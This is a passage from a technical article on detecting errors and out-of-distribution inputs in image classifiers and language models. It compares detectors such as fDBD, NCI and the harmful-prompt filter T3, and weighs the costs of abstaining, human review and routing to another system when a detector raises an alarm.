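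The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, doubling the brightness of test images reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. The choice of target also affected which real detector looked best, as in the earlier comparison of two detectors on ImageNet.

If the goal is to detect a model's errors, it makes sense to build the detector from examples the model gets right. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* sets the detector's threshold using only correctly classified training images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* tested a related idea by leaving misclassified images out of the data used to build a detector. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that flagged actual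 errors stayed at 68%.

This reply answers part of the critique. An alarm on a familiar photo with several objects may be useful, since the network could easily choose the wrong label. It is also not a mistake to accept an SNLI example that the model gets right. But a dog labelled "cat" is an error by either standard, and Mahalanobis distance would still miss it. Predicting a failure also doesn't show whether unfamiliarity caused it.

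For image classifiers, the choice of target often makes little difference when an input belongs to a new class, because every label the classifier can give is wrong. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, most work in the field concerns inputs of this kind. The choice matters more for language models, which can often answer new kinds of questions correctly.

### Confidence under shift in language models

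A detector that predicts failure on familiar inputs may stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One task asked whether an item's price fell between two amounts in dollars. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%. But the AUROC for detecting its errors fell from 0.79 to 0.63 for a detector using the probabilities of the first tokens, and from 0.96 to 0.63 for a probe on the model's internal signals.

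Confidence became less useful under most of the ten shifts tested, but its AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 when the language of a factual task changed.

Huang and colleagues' own method relies on knowing which internal signals carry the key steps of a task. In the price task, one such signal might represent whether the price is above the lower limit. The method copies this signal from a new input into the model while it processes other inputs that it has answered correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model is probably still solving the task in the way that worked before. The method had an AUROC of 0.86 on prices in lira and performed best on eight of the ten shifts.

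The drawback is that researchers must first work out how the model solves the task, which they have done for very few tasks. The shifts were also fairly mild, such as typos, rewording and other languages, and they left the task unchanged. The results therefore provide little evidence about questions that need a fact or skill missing from training.

### One sample instead of many

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two detectors from image classification to language models. It counts any incorrect response as a hallucination. The detectors need only one response, but they require access to the model's weights and internal features.

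The idea is to treat each new token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the labels. Let z be the features just before the final layer, w_c and b_c the weights and bias for token c, and ĉ the token with the highest raw score. The detector fDBD measures how far z would have to move before token c caught up with ĉ:

D(c) = [(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + b_ĉ − b_c] / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

The numerator is the leading token's advantage in raw score. Liu and colleagues average D(c) over the strongest rivals, divide by ‖z − μ‖, where μ is the average of the training features, and then average over all tokens in the response. A small result raises the alarm. The other detector, NCI, measures how closely the features point towards the leading token's weights:

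NCI = w_ĉ · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖.

They can't calculate μ from a language model's full training data, so they instead use the point where all tokens' raw scores are as close to equal as possible.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CSQA, which tests common sense, and on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between samples, and perplexity is based on the average token probability.

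| Detector | Samples compared | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| NCI | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| fDBD | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Using ten samples instead of three hardly improved SelfCheckGPT on AQuA. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for fDBD and 0.59 to 0.70 for semantic entropy. On the larger Qwen3-32B, fDBD again beat perplexity on all three sets. Computing fDBD added less than 3% to the time per token.

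Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing samples gave weak results because there are many valid ways to reason to the same answer. A user could avoid much of this problem by comparing only the final answers, as a majority vote does. The single-sample detectors' advantage can also shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

Despite the paper's title, these tests don't measure how well the detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs. Grade-school mathematics is common in training data, and Liu and colleagues scored the detectors by whether the response was wrong. The detectors' scores depend on how clearly the model favours one token over the others, so they may miss errors that the model makes with great confidence. The AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, suggests that the scores still give some indication of which answers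 are wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't separately test errors that recur in every sample.

### Treating harmful prompts as unusual

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, applied OOD detection to safety. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts that differ from them. It needs no harmful examples. Three separate text encoders turn each prompt into lists of numbers, so T3 doesn't need access to the model it protects. T3 then compares the prompt's position with those of its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts.

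The table gives results for the version of T3 that did best on offensive text. The last column shows the share of safe prompts that T3 flagged at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts.

| Test | Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic online comments | 0.97 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.96 | 17.3% |
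| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| XSTest | Harmful requests that resemble safe ones | 0.58 | 87.6% |

DuoGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, flagged 75.2% of safe prompts in OffensEval at the same threshold. Most standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flagged over 90%.

The best results may partly reflect differences between the sources of the texts. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions written for AI assistants, while the offensive texts came from places such as social media. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would score well. T3 did much worse on XSTest, where the harmful requests closely resemble safe ones. The XSTest results suggest that many harmful requests use normal language, whereas Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks have to depart from it.

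T3 did better on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look risky. It flagged 25.2% of the safe prompts, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for another safety model, Llama Guard 3. But "out of distribution" here means unlike a collection of safe prompts. A harmful request may be about a subject the language model knows well, so T3's score is weak evidence of whether repeated attempts would be correct.

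### Errors prevented and answers lost

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. To judge it, we need to know what share of errors it catches at that threshold, what share of correct answers it wrongly flags, and how common errors are.

Suppose 90% of 10,000 inputs are familiar and 10% are unfamiliar, with the success rates from the earlier worked example (θ = 0.95 and θ = 0.02 respectively). A single attempt at each gives 8,570 correct answers and 1,430 errors. A detector that flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers would withhold 858 errors and 857 correct answers. Of the 8,285 answers that remain, 572 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 14.3% to 6.9%.

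About half of the flagged answers are wrong, so withholding them is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. More generally, withholding is worthwhile when qH > (1 − q)V, where q is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, H is the harm of a wrong answer and V is the value of a correct one.

If the model were right 98% of the time, the same detector would stop 120 errors and withhold 980 correct answers. Its AUROC would be unchanged, but it would be worth using only if a wrong answer did over eight times as much harm as a correct one does good.

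A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would do better in the worked example. It would stop 980 errors and lose only 20 correct answers, but 450 errors on familiar inputs would remain. If the model got 80% of the unfamiliar inputs right, as with the brightened images, the same detector would stop 200 errors and lose 800 correct answers.

Hamidieh and colleagues withheld the least certain 20% of a system's answers, measuring uncertainty either by disagreement between models or by samples from one model. On HotpotQA, 69.2% of the remaining answers were right using disagreement between models, compared with 66.2% using samples from one model, a difference of 24 errors in 800 answers. With either method, going from 10% withheld to 20% removed roughly one correct answer for every wrong one. Disagreement between models raised accuracy less on TriviaQA, from 69.0% to 70.2%, and lowered it on TruthfulQA,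 from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Published false-alarm figures labelled FPR@95 can measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues set their detector's threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and report how many safe texts it flags. Li and colleagues set theirs to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report how many unfamiliar inputs it misses.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that evaluating a detector on only one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset gives optimistic results, because the outliers used to tune it may differ from those that appear in use. They proposed adding a third dataset, so that researchers tune the detector on one kind of outlier and test it on another.

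### After an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain. In the worked example, this leaves 1,715 inputs unanswered, half of which the model had answered correctly. If most alarms are for rare subjects, people who ask about them will get little help. Training a model to say "I don't know" still loses correct answers. Abstaining may also be impossible for a physical system, since a car on a freeway has to take some action.

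Yang and colleagues suggest using OOD detection to bring in human oversight. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each input would need about 143 hours to check the 1,715 alarms. If the reviewer answered 95% of them correctly, about 1,630 would be right instead of 857. But with the model that was right 98% of the time, about eight in nine alarms would be false, and a reviewer might start approving answers without much checking.

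Routing the input to another system is usually faster, but it only helps if that system is more accurate than the first on the flagged inputs. In the worked example, 50% of the first model's answers to these inputs are correct. If the second system is right on 70% of them, routing raises the number of correct answers from 857 to about 1,200. If it is right on only 40%, the number falls to 686. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the second system may do poorly on the same inputs as the first.

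The right response also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the question is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify it will probably help more than switching models. If the model lacks a fact, a search or a better-informed model may supply it. Most detectors give only a single score, which doesn't distinguish these cases. Comparing several answers from each of several models can give some indication. If every model varies its own answers, that suggests the question allows several answers. If each model repeats one answer but the models disagree with each other, that suggests at least some of them lack the fact.
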